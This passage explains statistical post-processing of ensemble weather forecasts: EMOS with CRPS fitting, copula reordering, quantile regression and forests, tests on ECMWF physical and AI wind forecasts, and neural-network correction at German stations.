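CRPS = σ × { z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }, with z = (y − μ)/σ.

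Here y is the observation, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. Replacing μ and σ² with the two EMOS equations makes the average score a function of the coefficients, and a standard optimisation program searches for the coefficients that minimise it. The search can stop at a local minimum instead of the lowest point overall, so the result can depend on the starting values.

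If the temperature in the worked example turns out to be 8 °C, the EMOS forecast scores 1.37 and the raw ensemble 2.04. If it turns out to be 5 °C, EMOS scores 0.56 and the raw ensemble 0.24, because a narrow forecast gets a better score when it is right. The width is fitted to give the best overall score across all the days.

The traditional alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the past observations most probable. For a normal distribution this means minimising the average of

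½ ln(2πσ²) + z²/2.

This penalty rises with the square of z, so the second term is four times as large for an observation 4 standard deviations from the mean as for one at 2, whereas the CRPS is only 2.4 times as large. A few bad misses can therefore push a maximum-likelihood fit towards wide distributions. In the Pacific Northwest, intervals meant to contain 66.7 per cent of temperature observations contained 72.7 per cent with maximum likelihood and 68.6 per cent with minimum CRPS. The minimum-CRPS intervals were also 8 per cent narrower. The average CRPS barely differed, at 1.615 with maximum likelihood and 1.606 with minimum CRPS.

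In theory, maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation should give nearly the same coefficients if the assumed distribution has the right shape. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, using ECMWF temperature forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe from 2011 to 2016. With a normal distribution, maximum likelihood gave forecasts that were too wide, while minimum CRPS gave sharper ones but left too many observations in the extreme tails. With Student's t distribution, a bell curve with a parameter that makes large errors more likely, the two fits became almost identical, and the CRPS of the minimum-CRPS version improved in 80 per cent of the combinations of station and lead time. In simulations with the correct distribution, maximum likelihood was slightly better at recovering the true coefficients. A gap between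 the two methods thus suggests that the assumed distribution has the wrong shape.

### The test of spring 2000

The Washington ensemble ran on 102 days between 12 January and 30 June 2000. Gneiting and colleagues compared its 48-hour forecasts with 16,015 pressure observations and 56,489 temperature observations from this period. For each forecast they fitted EMOS to the 40 most recent days with data, using one set of coefficients for the whole region. They tested it on the 39 days of forecasts from 24 April onwards.

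The study compared EMOS with the raw ensemble and with a bias-corrected ensemble, made by regressing the observations on each member separately. Five members divide the possible values into six intervals, four of which lie between the lowest and highest members. If the observation is equally likely to fall in any of the six, the ensemble range should contain it 66.7 per cent of the time. The table compares this range with the 66.7 per cent EMOS prediction interval.

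| Quantity | Forecast | RMS error of the mean | CRPS | Average interval width | Observations inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (mb) | Raw ensemble | 2.73 | 1.61 | 3.93 | 53.9% |
| Pressure (mb) | Bias-corrected | 2.69 | 1.66 | 2.77 | 40.7% |
| Pressure (mb) | EMOS | 2.48 | 1.39 | 4.71 | 65.9% |
| Temperature (°C) | Raw ensemble | 3.18 | 2.07 | 2.55 | 28.7% |
| Temperature (°C) | Bias-corrected | 2.95 | 1.89 | 2.44 | 31.1% |
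| Temperature (°C) | EMOS | 2.91 | 1.61 | 5.43 | 68.6% |

Gneiting and colleagues report in their abstract that EMOS had a root-mean-square error for pressure 9 per cent lower than the bias-corrected ensemble's. Calculated from the errors in the table, the reduction is closer to 8 per cent, and 9 per cent is the reduction relative to the raw ensemble. EMOS improved on the bias-corrected ensemble's CRPS by 16 per cent for pressure and 15 per cent for temperature. They computed the ensembles' CRPS from a bell curve fitted to the members. Scoring the temperature members directly would have raised the bias-corrected ensemble's CRPS from 1.89 to 1.95, slightly increasing EMOS's lead.

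For temperature, EMOS reduced the error of the mean by only about 1 per cent compared with bias correction, so nearly all of its gain in CRPS came from the wider distribution. For pressure, correcting each member separately narrowed the ensemble further, as such corrections tend to do, and worsened its calibration.

In 28 per cent of the pressure cases, the EMOS interval was narrower than the raw ensemble range. On one day at Hope Airport, the members ran from 1003.7 to 1016.8 mb, while the EMOS interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 mb, about a third as wide, and still contained the observation. The fitted d that day was zero because spread and error had hardly been related over the previous 40 days, so the interval's width depended only on c, which was 5.74. The standard deviation was the square root of c, or 2.4 mb, and a two-thirds interval extends 0.97 standard deviations to each side, for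 a total width of 4.6 mb.

For pressure, d was negligible on most of the test days, so EMOS's gain came mainly from better weights and a constant variance of about the right size. The day's ensemble spread, which had motivated the method, contributed little. With EMOS+, d was mostly above zero, but the scores were no better.

The test covered only 39 days of one spring, and Gneiting and colleagues had used the same days to choose the 40-day window. This probably improved the results only slightly, since the scores hardly changed for windows of 30 to 45 days. A more serious limit is that the whole region shares a single set of coefficients, which, like a pooled MOS equation, cannot correct an error that affects only one valley.

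### ECMWF's test at thousands of stations

ECMWF later tried EMOS with separate coefficients for every station. *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts* (Richardson, 2015) describes the test, which used forecasts from January 2002 to March 2014 and covered about 4,000 stations for temperature and wind and 3,000 for rain and cloud cover. ECMWF had tried several methods in preliminary work, and EMOS gave the best results for all four quantities. The best training periods were much longer than in the Pacific Northwest, for example two years for temperature.

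The ensemble had 52 members: one high-resolution forecast, one unperturbed "control" forecast at lower resolution, and 50 perturbed forecasts. EMOS gave each of the first two its own weight and gave the perturbed forecasts a common weight. The high-resolution forecast received a very high weight for the first few days, and even at ten days its weight was significantly higher than that of any single perturbed forecast.

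EMOS improved temperature and cloud forecasts by about two days of lead time on average over Europe, so a corrected six-day temperature forecast had about the same CRPS as a raw four-day one. The gain was larger for wind and at least one day for rain. Only four of the more than 4,000 stations had worse temperature forecasts after correction. Gneiting cites earlier work at ECMWF in which temperature forecasts gained more, two to four days, and improved most in rugged terrain and along coasts, where the raw forecasts were poor.

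ECMWF's large-scale forecasts gain about one day of lead time per decade of development, so Richardson equates the benefit of EMOS with 10 to 20 years of work on the model. This comparison slightly favors EMOS because it sets forecasts for single stations, where representativeness error is large, against forecasts of broad atmospheric fields, where it matters much less. The percentage gain for temperature is more telling, because it was about the same in 2014 as in 2004 even though the raw forecasts had improved. EMOS kept its advantage over this decade, although Neilley and Hanson had suggested that better models would leave less for statistics to correct.

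EMOS is still in regular use. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) fits EMOS at each site and lead time before combining forecasts from several models. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) applies it to both physical and AI ensembles.

### Distributions for wind and rain

A normal distribution extends below zero, which is harmless for temperature in °C but impossible for wind speed. If its mean and standard deviation are both 2 m/s, it puts 16 per cent of the probability on negative speeds. The usual remedy is a truncated normal distribution, which cuts off everything below zero and scales up the rest to total 100 per cent. Here truncation raises the mean to about 2.6 m/s, so the a + b × ensemble mean in the equation is no longer the forecast's mean. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial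 interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) still uses the truncated normal for wind and the ordinary normal for temperature. ECMWF's test applied the truncated normal to the square root of the wind speed.

Gneiting gives an example from The Dalles, a windsurfing spot in the Columbia River Gorge in Oregon. Two days ahead, the eight ensemble members forecast maximum winds of 10.1 to 13.3 knots. The midpoint of the EMOS distribution was 15.3 knots, higher than every member's forecast, and the observed maximum was 18 knots.

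Rain needs a more unusual distribution, because many days have exactly zero and the wet days include a few very large amounts. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) uses the generalized extreme value distribution, a family of curves that can have a long upper tail, and censors it at zero. Censoring moves all the probability below zero onto zero, where it becomes the chance of a dry day. Truncation would discard that probability, so every forecast would give a dry day no chance. The share of ensemble members with no rain now helps set the curve's position, and the average difference between members replaces the variance in setting its width. ECMWF chose the same distribution for its test.

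### Restoring the links between places and variables

EMOS corrects each place, variable and lead time separately, which is enough for someone who needs only the temperature at one airport. But a road crew needs to know whether rain and frost will come together, and a flood forecaster needs to know how much rain will fall in neighbouring valleys on the same day. Separate EMOS distributions for two valleys give the chance of heavy rain in each, but not the chance of heavy rain in both. *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach* (2017) notes that corrections for river forecasting must therefore rebuild the links between places, times and variables.

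The raw ensemble does contain such links, because each member is one physically consistent forecast. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, describe how to carry them over to the corrected forecast. (A copula is a function that describes how several quantities depend on one another, apart from their individual distributions.) Ensemble copula coupling has three steps:

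1. Correct each place and variable separately, with EMOS or a similar method.
2. Take as many values from each corrected distribution as the raw ensemble has members. For three members these can be the values with 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the probability below them.
3. Hand the values out in the raw order. If a member had the r-th smallest raw forecast at a place, it receives the r-th smallest corrected value there.

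Suppose three members forecast rain in a northern and a southern valley that drain into the same river. After EMOS, the three values are 4, 8 and 16 mm for the north and 3, 6 and 12 mm for the south. The table shows the northern and southern values paired first at random and then by ensemble copula coupling.

| Member | Raw forecast, north and south (mm) | Random pairing (mm) | Total (mm) | Raw order restored (mm) | Total (mm) |
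|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 12 | 16 | 4 and 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 and 8 | 8 and 3 | 11 | 16 and 12 | 28 |
| 3 | 5 and 4 | 16 and 6 | 22 | 8 and 6 | 14 |

Both versions contain the same values for each valley, so they would score equally on any test of one valley alone. The restored order, however, keeps member 2 the wettest in both valleys, as it was before the correction. If the river floods when the two amounts add up to more than 25 mm, the restored order gives a one-in-three chance of a flood, while the random pairing gives none.

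The Schaake shuffle takes the order from past weather instead. *The Schaake shuffle* (Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2004) introduced it for forecasts of rain and temperature. To apply it here, a forecaster picks three past dates. If the northern valley had 6, 0 and 12 mm on those dates and the southern valley had 0, 3 and 9 mm, the northern ranks are 2, 1, 3 and the southern ranks are 1, 2, 3. Arranging each valley's corrected values by these ranks gives the pairs 8 and 3, 4 and 6, and 16 and 12 mm, with totals of 11, 10 and 28 mm.

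How much the reordering helps depends on how strongly the errors are linked. Schefzik and colleagues tested ensemble copula coupling on two-day forecasts for Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg together, after correcting each city separately with a related method, Bayesian model averaging. They measured the results with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. For pressure, the separate corrections barely improved the score, from 1.478 to 1.473, and restoring the order lowered it to 1.428. For temperature, the separate corrections lowered the score from 2.342 to 1.929, and restoring the order made almost no difference, because temperature errors are nearly unrelated between cities 250 to 400 km apart. Temperature errors are closely related at short distances, so on a map of 1,221 grid boxes over Germany and its surroundings, random draws from the separate distributions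 produced a noisy pattern, while the reordered values formed a realistic one.

Ensemble copula coupling takes its order from the raw ensemble, so it reflects the weather of the day but copies any mistake in how the model relates the weather at different places. It can also produce only as many members as the raw ensemble has. The Schaake shuffle takes its order from past observations and can produce more members if the archive is large enough. But in its basic form it ignores the current forecast, so it may apply the rain pattern of a passing front to a day of scattered thunderstorms. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) reduces this problem by choosing past dates on which the ensemble forecast resembled today's.

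Neither the Schaake shuffle nor ensemble copula coupling is clearly better. *Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015) cites only one direct comparison. The Schaake shuffle did better in many of its settings, but the raw ensemble had just 11 members, which put ensemble copula coupling at a disadvantage. More comparisons were available by 2022, and *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) reports that the two methods often performed about equally well in them.

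## Quantile regression on ECMWF's physical and AI wind forecasts

EMOS requires someone to choose the shape of the corrected distribution first, and for wind the choice is not obvious. Statisticians have tried the truncated normal, the log-normal, the gamma and several others. Quantile regression avoids the choice by predicting percentiles separately. One equation gives the speed that the wind has a 10 per cent chance of staying below, another gives the median, and enough of these equations together approximate the whole distribution.

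Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, applied both methods to wind forecasts from two ensembles that ECMWF runs side by side, one from the physical IFS and one from the AI-based AIFS. Their results help show which correction works better and how much of the difference between the physical and AI models remains after correction.

### The pinball loss

Least squares leads to an average, so it cannot fit a percentile. Quantile regression replaces the squared error with the pinball loss, which charges different rates for forecasts that are too low and too high. Let τ (tau) be the percentile written as a fraction, q the forecast and y the observation. Then

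loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

For the 90th percentile, τ is 0.9. If the wind reaches 10 m/s, a forecast of 8 m/s has a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a forecast of 12 m/s has a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

The loss penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the fit moves upwards until about 90 per cent of the observations lie below it. Suppose q lies above eight of ten past observations. Raising it by 0.1 m/s adds 0.01 to the penalty on each of those eight days but removes 0.09 on each of the other two, so the total falls by 0.10. Once q lies above nine of the ten, the same step adds 0.09 and removes 0.09, so the total stops falling. Only the number of observations on each side affects this balance, so a freak reading of 40 m/s raises the 90th percentile no more than one of 15 m/s would,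 as long as both lie above it.

For the median, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all percentiles, so quantile regression can minimize the same score as a minimum-CRPS fit of EMOS, one percentile at a time.

### Splines and crossing percentiles

Kocsis and Baran use the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the raw ensemble as predictors in their equations. They pass each predictor through a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces joined end to end, and add the three results. This allows the slope to differ between light and strong winds, whereas a straight-line equation would apply the same slope to both. A spline flexible enough to fit real curvature can also fit noise, so they penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring coefficients.

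The equations predict the logarithm of the wind speed (plus 0.01 m/s, because the logarithm of zero is undefined), which keeps the final forecasts from going meaningfully below zero. Percentiles can be converted directly back to wind speeds, whereas an average would need a further correction. If half of the logarithms lie below 2, half of the wind speeds lie below e², or 7.4 m/s. But the logarithm gives errors at low wind speeds more weight in the fit, so forecasting 0.5 m/s when the wind is 1 m/s counts about as much as forecasting 10 m/s when it is 20 m/s.

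Fitting each percentile separately can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that for a forecast of x m/s, the fitted 80th percentile is 1 + 1.2x and the 90th is 4 + 0.9x. At x = 5 they are 7 and 8.5 m/s, but at x = 12 they are 15.4 and 14.8 m/s. The wind would then have an 80 per cent chance of staying below 15.4 m/s but a 90 per cent chance of staying below 14.8 m/s, which is impossible. Kocsis and Baran prevent this by fitting the percentiles together, with constraints that keep them in order. They fit 50 evenly spaced levels, from 1/51 to 50/51, which gives as many values as the raw ensemble has members.

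### Quantile regression forests

A quantile regression forest finds percentiles without any equation, by grouping similar past forecasts and looking up the weather that followed. Taillardat, Mestre and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, adapted it to the 35-member ensemble of Météo-France, the French weather service. For wind it works as follows:

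1. Take the past forecasts for a station and find the threshold that best divides them in two, such as a median forecast above or below 6 m/s. The best threshold leaves the observations in each group as alike as possible.
2. Divide each group again in the same way, down to a final size set at 20 cases. The result is a decision tree.
3. Grow 400 such trees. Each uses a random resample of the cases, and each split considers only a random subset of the predictors, so the trees differ.
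4. Send a new forecast down every tree to its final group, and average the distributions of the observations in those groups.

Every value in the forecast distribution is therefore a past reading, so the forest never predicts a negative wind, but it also can't predict one stronger than any in its training data. If the strongest wind in that data was 24 m/s, the forest gives no chance of 25 m/s, even when every ensemble member predicts 30 m/s. EMOS would extend its line into that range, though without data to support it. For heavy rain, French researchers later fitted a parametric upper tail to the forest's output.

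Taillardat and colleagues compared forests with EMOS at 87 French stations, for forecasts up to 54 hours ahead. They had four years of data and scored the last two, leaving out each month in turn and training on the rest. A smaller forest used only the month and statistics of the variable it was correcting. A larger one used more than 40 predictors, including forecasts of humidity-related temperatures aloft, radiation and snow. For temperature, the smaller forest had a CRPS very similar to that of EMOS, while the larger one had the best CRPS at almost every station, so most of the advantage over EMOS came from the extra predictors. At Lyon, the CRPS of the 36-hour temperature forecasts was 1.22 raw, 0.80 with EMOS and 0.79 with the larger forest. For wind, even the smaller forest did better than EMOS on average, which Taillardat and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of choosing a distribution.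 The forest also had more training data, because the wind version of EMOS performed best with a sliding window of one year.

A forest can also keep two separate scenarios, whereas EMOS with a normal distribution must merge them into a single peak. In a forecast for Carcassonne, the raw ensemble members fell into two clusters. The forest kept both, and the observed temperature matched one of them. Near Paris, the forest did not keep a similar split, and the observation fell between the two clusters. These are selected examples, so they show what the method can do but not how often it does it.

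The 400 trees are too many to inspect, but their reliance on a predictor can be measured by shuffling its values among the cases and recording how much the error grows. The centre of the ensemble mattered most, followed by its outer percentiles and the month. Standard deviation mattered hardly more than random numbers, since the percentiles already contain the information about spread. For temperatures at 3 am, infrared radiation mattered more than visible light, and at noon the order reversed, as expected from the physics.

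### The wind test of autumn 2025

Kocsis and Baran used IFS and AIFS ensemble forecasts from July to November 2025 for 9,246 weather stations around the world. Both ensembles had 50 members and ran up to 15 days ahead, with a grid spacing of about 9 km for the IFS and about 30 km for the AIFS. This version of the AIFS, which ECMWF trained to minimise the CRPS, became operational on 1 July. It produces a forecast ten times faster than the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy, so it would be useful even if it were only as accurate as the IFS.

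Both corrections were trained on the most recent 60 days, with separate fits for each lead time. EMOS used a truncated normal distribution and separate coefficients for each station, while quantile regression shared coefficients within groups of stations. The summer data went into the first training window, which left 79 days for scoring, from 13 September to 30 November.

Both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than the climatology baseline, which consisted of the station's 50 most recent wind readings. One likely reason is representativeness error, which affects the raw forecasts but not a station's past readings. Both ensembles also had much too little spread and forecast winds that were somewhat too strong. After either correction, both were significantly better than climatology up to day 11.

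The table compares the AIFS with the IFS after the same post-processing. The last two columns give the share of all stations where each model's CRPS was significantly better than the other's.

| Forecast | Lead time | CRPS of AIFS relative to IFS | IFS better | AIFS better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Day 1 | 4.6% higher | 35% | 29% |
| Raw | Day 10 | 3.7% higher | 29% | 23% |
| EMOS | Day 1 | 2.7% higher | 18% | 7% |
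| EMOS | Day 10 | 0.1% lower | 8% | 8% |
| Quantile regression | Day 1 | 2.8% higher | 18% | 8% |
| Quantile regression | Day 10 | equal | 10% | 9% |

Before correction, one model was clearly better at almost two-thirds of stations on day 1, but these stations were split fairly evenly between the two models. Much of the difference probably depended on which model's grid point happened to suit the station, and a correction removes that kind of difference. After correction with EMOS, the IFS kept a significant overall lead up to day 4 and again on day 15. In between, there was no statistically significant difference between the two models.

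Kocsis and Baran suggest that the finer grid of the IFS partly explains why its raw forecasts performed better than those of the AIFS. They also point out that in ECMWF's own comparison, for February to September 2024, the raw AIFS performed better in the tropics and in the north. That comparison covered a different period and different stations.

The global averages mostly reflect the northern hemisphere, because 81 per cent of the stations lie north of 20°N. In the tropics, correction reversed the ranking. On day 10, the raw IFS was significantly better at 34 per cent of tropical stations and the raw AIFS at 23.5 per cent. After EMOS, the AIFS was better at 14 per cent and the IFS at 5 per cent. With either correction, the AIFS was ahead in the tropics at every lead time, although most stations showed no significant difference.

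### EMOS against quantile regression

EMOS had the lower CRPS up to day 7 for both models, but the difference was significant only for the first three days with the IFS and the first four with the AIFS. Quantile regression was better calibrated at all the lead times that Kocsis and Baran examined in detail. It also predicted the 5th percentile significantly better than EMOS throughout the 15 days, and generally did better at the 10th. EMOS tended to predict the higher percentiles better at short range, but it was significantly worse at the 95th after day 7.

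The truncated normal may fit light winds poorly, which would explain the result at the lowest percentiles. Taillardat and colleagues used a related distribution for wind in France and found that too many observations fell below nearly all of the EMOS forecast distribution. The logarithm in the quantile equations may also have helped, since it gives more weight to errors in light winds.

EMOS probably also led in CRPS because of how the two methods used their data. At one station and lead time, EMOS had 60 cases to fit four coefficients. Quantile regression needs a constant and three splines for each of its 50 percentiles. If each spline had eight coefficients, that would be 25 coefficients per percentile and 1,250 in all. The constraints and the penalty limit how much these coefficients can vary, but 60 cases are still far too few, especially at the extremes. Only about six of 60 observations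 lie above the 90th percentile, and about one lies above the highest percentile in the fit.

Kocsis and Baran therefore sorted the stations into 100 clusters of about 92 stations each, which raises the number of cases per fit to roughly 5,500. On each forecast date, they grouped stations with similar wind speeds and forecast errors over the previous 60 days. The grouping did not use location, so a cluster can contain stations on different continents. As with pooled MOS equations, the fit becomes more stable but loses some local detail.

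The study compares a simple local correction with a flexible shared one, so it cannot separate the effects of flexibility and sharing. The French forests were trained on years of data, enough for each station to have its own forest, and in that case the flexible method did better.

Sixty days of training data were barely enough to fit even EMOS's four coefficients. When those data included an extremely strong wind, EMOS sometimes produced an absurd distribution with a large negative centre and a huge width. Kocsis and Baran added a penalty to prevent this. They also tried a 30-day window, but the fits were unstable for forecasts more than ten days ahead. ECMWF's earlier test of EMOS found that two years of training data worked best for temperature, so longer training might improve both corrections here.

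The scores may not hold year-round, because the sample covers only one complete season, a northern autumn, and a model's wind errors may change with the season. They also do not apply directly to the current models, because ECMWF replaced both on 12 May 2026.

### Whether other AI forecasts need correction

*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, noted that these models already do some post-processing implicitly, and left open how much more they could gain from it. A network trained on analyses learns not to run too warm compared with them, whereas a physical model with that bias keeps it. AI models might therefore need less correction than physical ones, but the difference between a grid cell and a station remains.

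Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad (2024) measured that remaining error in Norway in *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model*. They took forecasts up to 60 hours ahead from several physical models and from Huawei's Pangu-Weather, an AI model that gives a single forecast. They corrected these with a small neural network, trained with the pinball loss on 2021 data from 183 stations and tested on 2022 data. The network outputs the coefficients of a polynomial in an order that forces the percentiles to rise, so they cannot cross.

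For temperature, correction reduced the errors of Pangu-Weather and the ECMWF models by up to about half. Part of Pangu-Weather's improvement in CRPS comes from turning a single number into a distribution. If a forecast is unbiased and its errors follow a bell curve, replacing it with a distribution of the right width, centred on the same value, lowers the expected CRPS by 29 per cent. Pangu-Weather's absolute error also fell, so the correction removed local errors as well.

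The raw Pangu-Weather wind forecasts varied only about 70 per cent as much as the observations, and their strongest wind of the year was about 6 m/s too weak on average. ECMWF's global models had much the same faults. After correction, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast were about equally good for both temperature and wind. But Bremnes and colleagues started Pangu-Weather from the ERA5 reanalysis, which may have given it an advantage it would not have in daily use.

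Resolution still mattered after correction. A regional physical ensemble with a 2.5 km grid had smaller systematic errors before correction and gained less from it, but its corrected temperature forecasts remained clearly the best up to at least 42 hours ahead.

In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) fed the single-forecast version of the AIFS into IMPROVER, a system that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology already used for physical models. They changed none of its settings, whereas Norway's correction was designed for the purpose. IMPROVER removes the bias at each grid point using the previous 30 days. It then converts the forecast into probabilities of passing a series of thresholds, and adjusts those probabilities to match how often each threshold was passed.

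They checked the results at 569 Australian stations over about 16 weeks of 2024, for temperature, dew point (a measure of humidity) and wind. Correction improved the AIFS forecasts about as much as it improved ECMWF's physical forecasts, in some cases by more than a day of lead time. Early in the forecast, the corrected AIFS distributions for temperature and dew point had a similar CRPS to the corrected ECMWF ensemble, although they came from a single run.

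Some bias remained because IMPROVER had corrected the forecasts towards a gridded analysis with its own errors, while the researchers scored them against stations. The remaining bias also drifted with lead time. Trotta and colleagues suggest that the training window partly explains this. A correction for a forecast ten days ahead can use only observations up to today, so it is ten days old by the day being forecast, and seasonal conditions may have changed.

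The Met Office uses IMPROVER too, and *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* tested it with the AIFS ensemble at British sites. The researchers fitted EMOS to temperature forecasts from October 2024 and scored the corrected forecasts from November to January. EMOS improved the AIFS ensemble about as much as it improved the Met Office's global physical ensemble. Correcting each ensemble before blending improved the blend, and correcting the blend again improved it further, especially at short lead times.

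They also worked out why blending helps. For two models with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1,

CRPS of the blend = w₁ × CRPS₁ + w₂ × CRPS₂ − w₁ × w₂ × D,

where D measures how far apart the two forecast distributions are. Suppose one model forecasts 4 °C, another forecasts 8 °C and the temperature turns out to be 6 °C. Each has a CRPS of 2. D is 4, so an equal blend scores 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1. Had both models forecast 8 °C, D would be zero and the blend would still score 2.

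At two days ahead, this disagreement lowered the CRPS by about 12 per cent in a blend of the AIFS and the Met Office's regional ensemble, about 11 per cent in a blend of the IFS and the same ensemble, and 9 per cent in a blend of the IFS and AIFS. The AIFS was trained on ERA5, which is produced with the IFS, so the two tend to make similar errors. The AIFS therefore helps a blend by being a different model, and another physical model would help almost as much. The researchers chose which model got the larger weight using the same months they scored, which makes the main blends look slightly better than they are.

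Correction can also change which AI model looks best. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) proposes comparing models only after applying the same simple correction to each. The method turns single forecasts into the probability distributions with the lowest CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never lowers any percentile. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) applied a related method to rainfall forecasts for Africa. After correction, GraphCast, an older Google model that gives a single forecast, was almost as good as the newer ensemble model FGN (WeatherNext 2).

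A new AI model may not have enough past forecasts to fit a correction. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) corrected GraphCast but had too few past forecasts to correct Google's GenCast ensemble. *Probabilistic Benchmarks and Post-Processing for Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Biegert, Koster and Lerch, 2026) compared several corrections on eight weather variables and found that the benefit depended on the variable, lead time, method and model.

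A correction that improves the average score can make forecasts of rare extremes worse. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* applied EMOS to forecasts of daily maximum temperature in 2022 and counted how often they predicted a local record for the month. For the first seven days, EMOS lowered WeatherNext 2's CRPS from 0.96 to 0.69 K. The raw forecasts predicted records 0.37 times as often as they occurred, while the corrected ones predicted them almost twice as often as they occurred. For the IFS ensemble, EMOS raised the ratio of predicted to observed records from a nearly correct 1.09 to 2.81. The reference was ERA5 on a coarse grid, so these figures are weak evidence about individual stations. But the cause is general, because records are so rare that they barely affect the average CRPS that EMOS minimises. After an extra correction fitted only to the record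 threshold, WeatherNext 2's score for records matched, within the uncertainty, that of a neural network trained to give extremes more weight.

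## Neural-network post-processing at German weather stations

EMOS corrects a temperature forecast using only the ensemble's temperature forecasts. The ensemble also forecasts cloud, humidity, radiation and wind, which may show when the temperature forecast is likely to be wrong. Quantile regression forests can use these predictors, but need years of data from each station. Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, instead trained a single small neural network for all of Germany's stations. The weather model stays fixed, as with EMOS, but the correction is more flexible.

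### How the network makes a correction

Later papers call the method a distributional regression network. It turns an ensemble forecast for a station into a normal distribution in four steps:

1. Collect the inputs. For each of 18 forecast variables, including temperature, cloud cover, soil moisture and wind aloft, the network receives the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. It also receives the station's latitude, longitude and altitude, and the altitude of the model's terrain there. That makes 40 numbers.
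2. Add two numbers that belong to this station alone, called its station vector or embedding. They have no preset meaning, because training chooses them along with the network's other parameters.
3. Pass all 42 numbers through a hidden layer. Each node in the layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds them up with a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero.
4. Compute two weighted sums of the node values. One is the mean μ of the forecast distribution and the other is its standard deviation σ.

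Training starts from random parameters. For each random batch of past cases, the program calculates the average CRPS with the same formula EMOS uses for a normal distribution, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers this average. Rasp and Lerch trained ten networks from different random starts and averaged their values of μ and σ, which made the results more stable.

EMOS is almost a special case of this network. Without the hidden layer, and with only the mean m and standard deviation s of the temperature forecasts as inputs, the network reduces to

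μ = a + b × m + e × s

σ = c + d × s + f × m.

If e and f are zero, this is EMOS with one set of coefficients for all stations. Rasp and Lerch's version of EMOS relates the standard deviation, not the variance, to the ensemble's spread. Trained on the same year of data, the six-parameter network and this global EMOS both had a CRPS of 1.01 °C.

Adding station vectors to the six-parameter network lowered the CRPS to 0.91. The vectors give each station its own a and c, while all stations still share the other coefficients. EMOS with all four coefficients fitted separately at each station scored 0.90, so nearly all the benefit of local fitting came from a and c, the constants that remove a station's bias and set its usual margin of error.

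The hidden layer allows the effect of one input to depend on another. Let T be the forecast temperature and C the forecast cloud cover, from 0 for a clear sky to 1 for an overcast one. Suppose that training has set one number in the station vector, v, to 1 for a station in a hollow and 0 for a station on a hillside. A node could then compute

h = max(0, v − C),

and the network could forecast μ = T − 4h. (Two more nodes, max(0, T) and max(0, −T), can carry T itself through the layer.) In the hollow, this subtracts 4 °C on a clear night, 2 °C under half cover and nothing under an overcast sky. On the hillside, h is always zero. A linear equation with the same inputs could make the hollow colder by a fixed amount, but any effect of cloud would have to be the same at both stations.

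### One year of training data against nine

Rasp and Lerch tested the method on two-day temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. They trained each correction twice, once on 2015 alone (about 181,000 pairs of forecasts and observations) and once on 2007–2015 (1.6 million pairs). They then scored it on 2016, when 499 stations had readings.

Boosted EMOS, one of the rival methods, can use the other forecast variables. It starts with every coefficient at zero, repeatedly finds the predictor that would most improve the fit, and changes that predictor's coefficient by a small step. Stopping early leaves the coefficients of less useful predictors at zero, much as forward screening leaves such predictors out in MOS.

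| Method | CRPS, trained on 2015 (°C) | CRPS, trained on 2007–2015 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Global EMOS | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Local EMOS | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Local boosted EMOS | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Local quantile regression forest | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Network without hidden layer, all inputs and station vectors | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Network with hidden layer, no station vectors | 0.90 | 0.86 |
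| Network with hidden layer and station vectors | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Eight more years of training data barely improved ordinary EMOS, because one year is enough to estimate its four coefficients. The forest improved most. It did worse than local EMOS with about 365 cases per station, but nearly matched boosted EMOS with nine years of data. The full network was the best method with either training set, and the longer record reduced its error further and increased the benefit of its hidden layer from 0.06 to 0.09 °C.

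Rasp and Lerch also used a larger network in the second test, with 512 hidden nodes for nine years of data instead of 50 for one year, which raised the number of parameters from 3,326 to 24,116. There were 54 training cases per parameter in the first test and 67 in the second. These ratios somewhat overstate the amount of independent data, since neighbouring stations often have the same forecast error on the same day. The one-year network could be this large only because it was trained on pooled data from every station. The station vectors allowed it to account for local differences despite the pooling, and without them its CRPS was no better than that of local EMOS.

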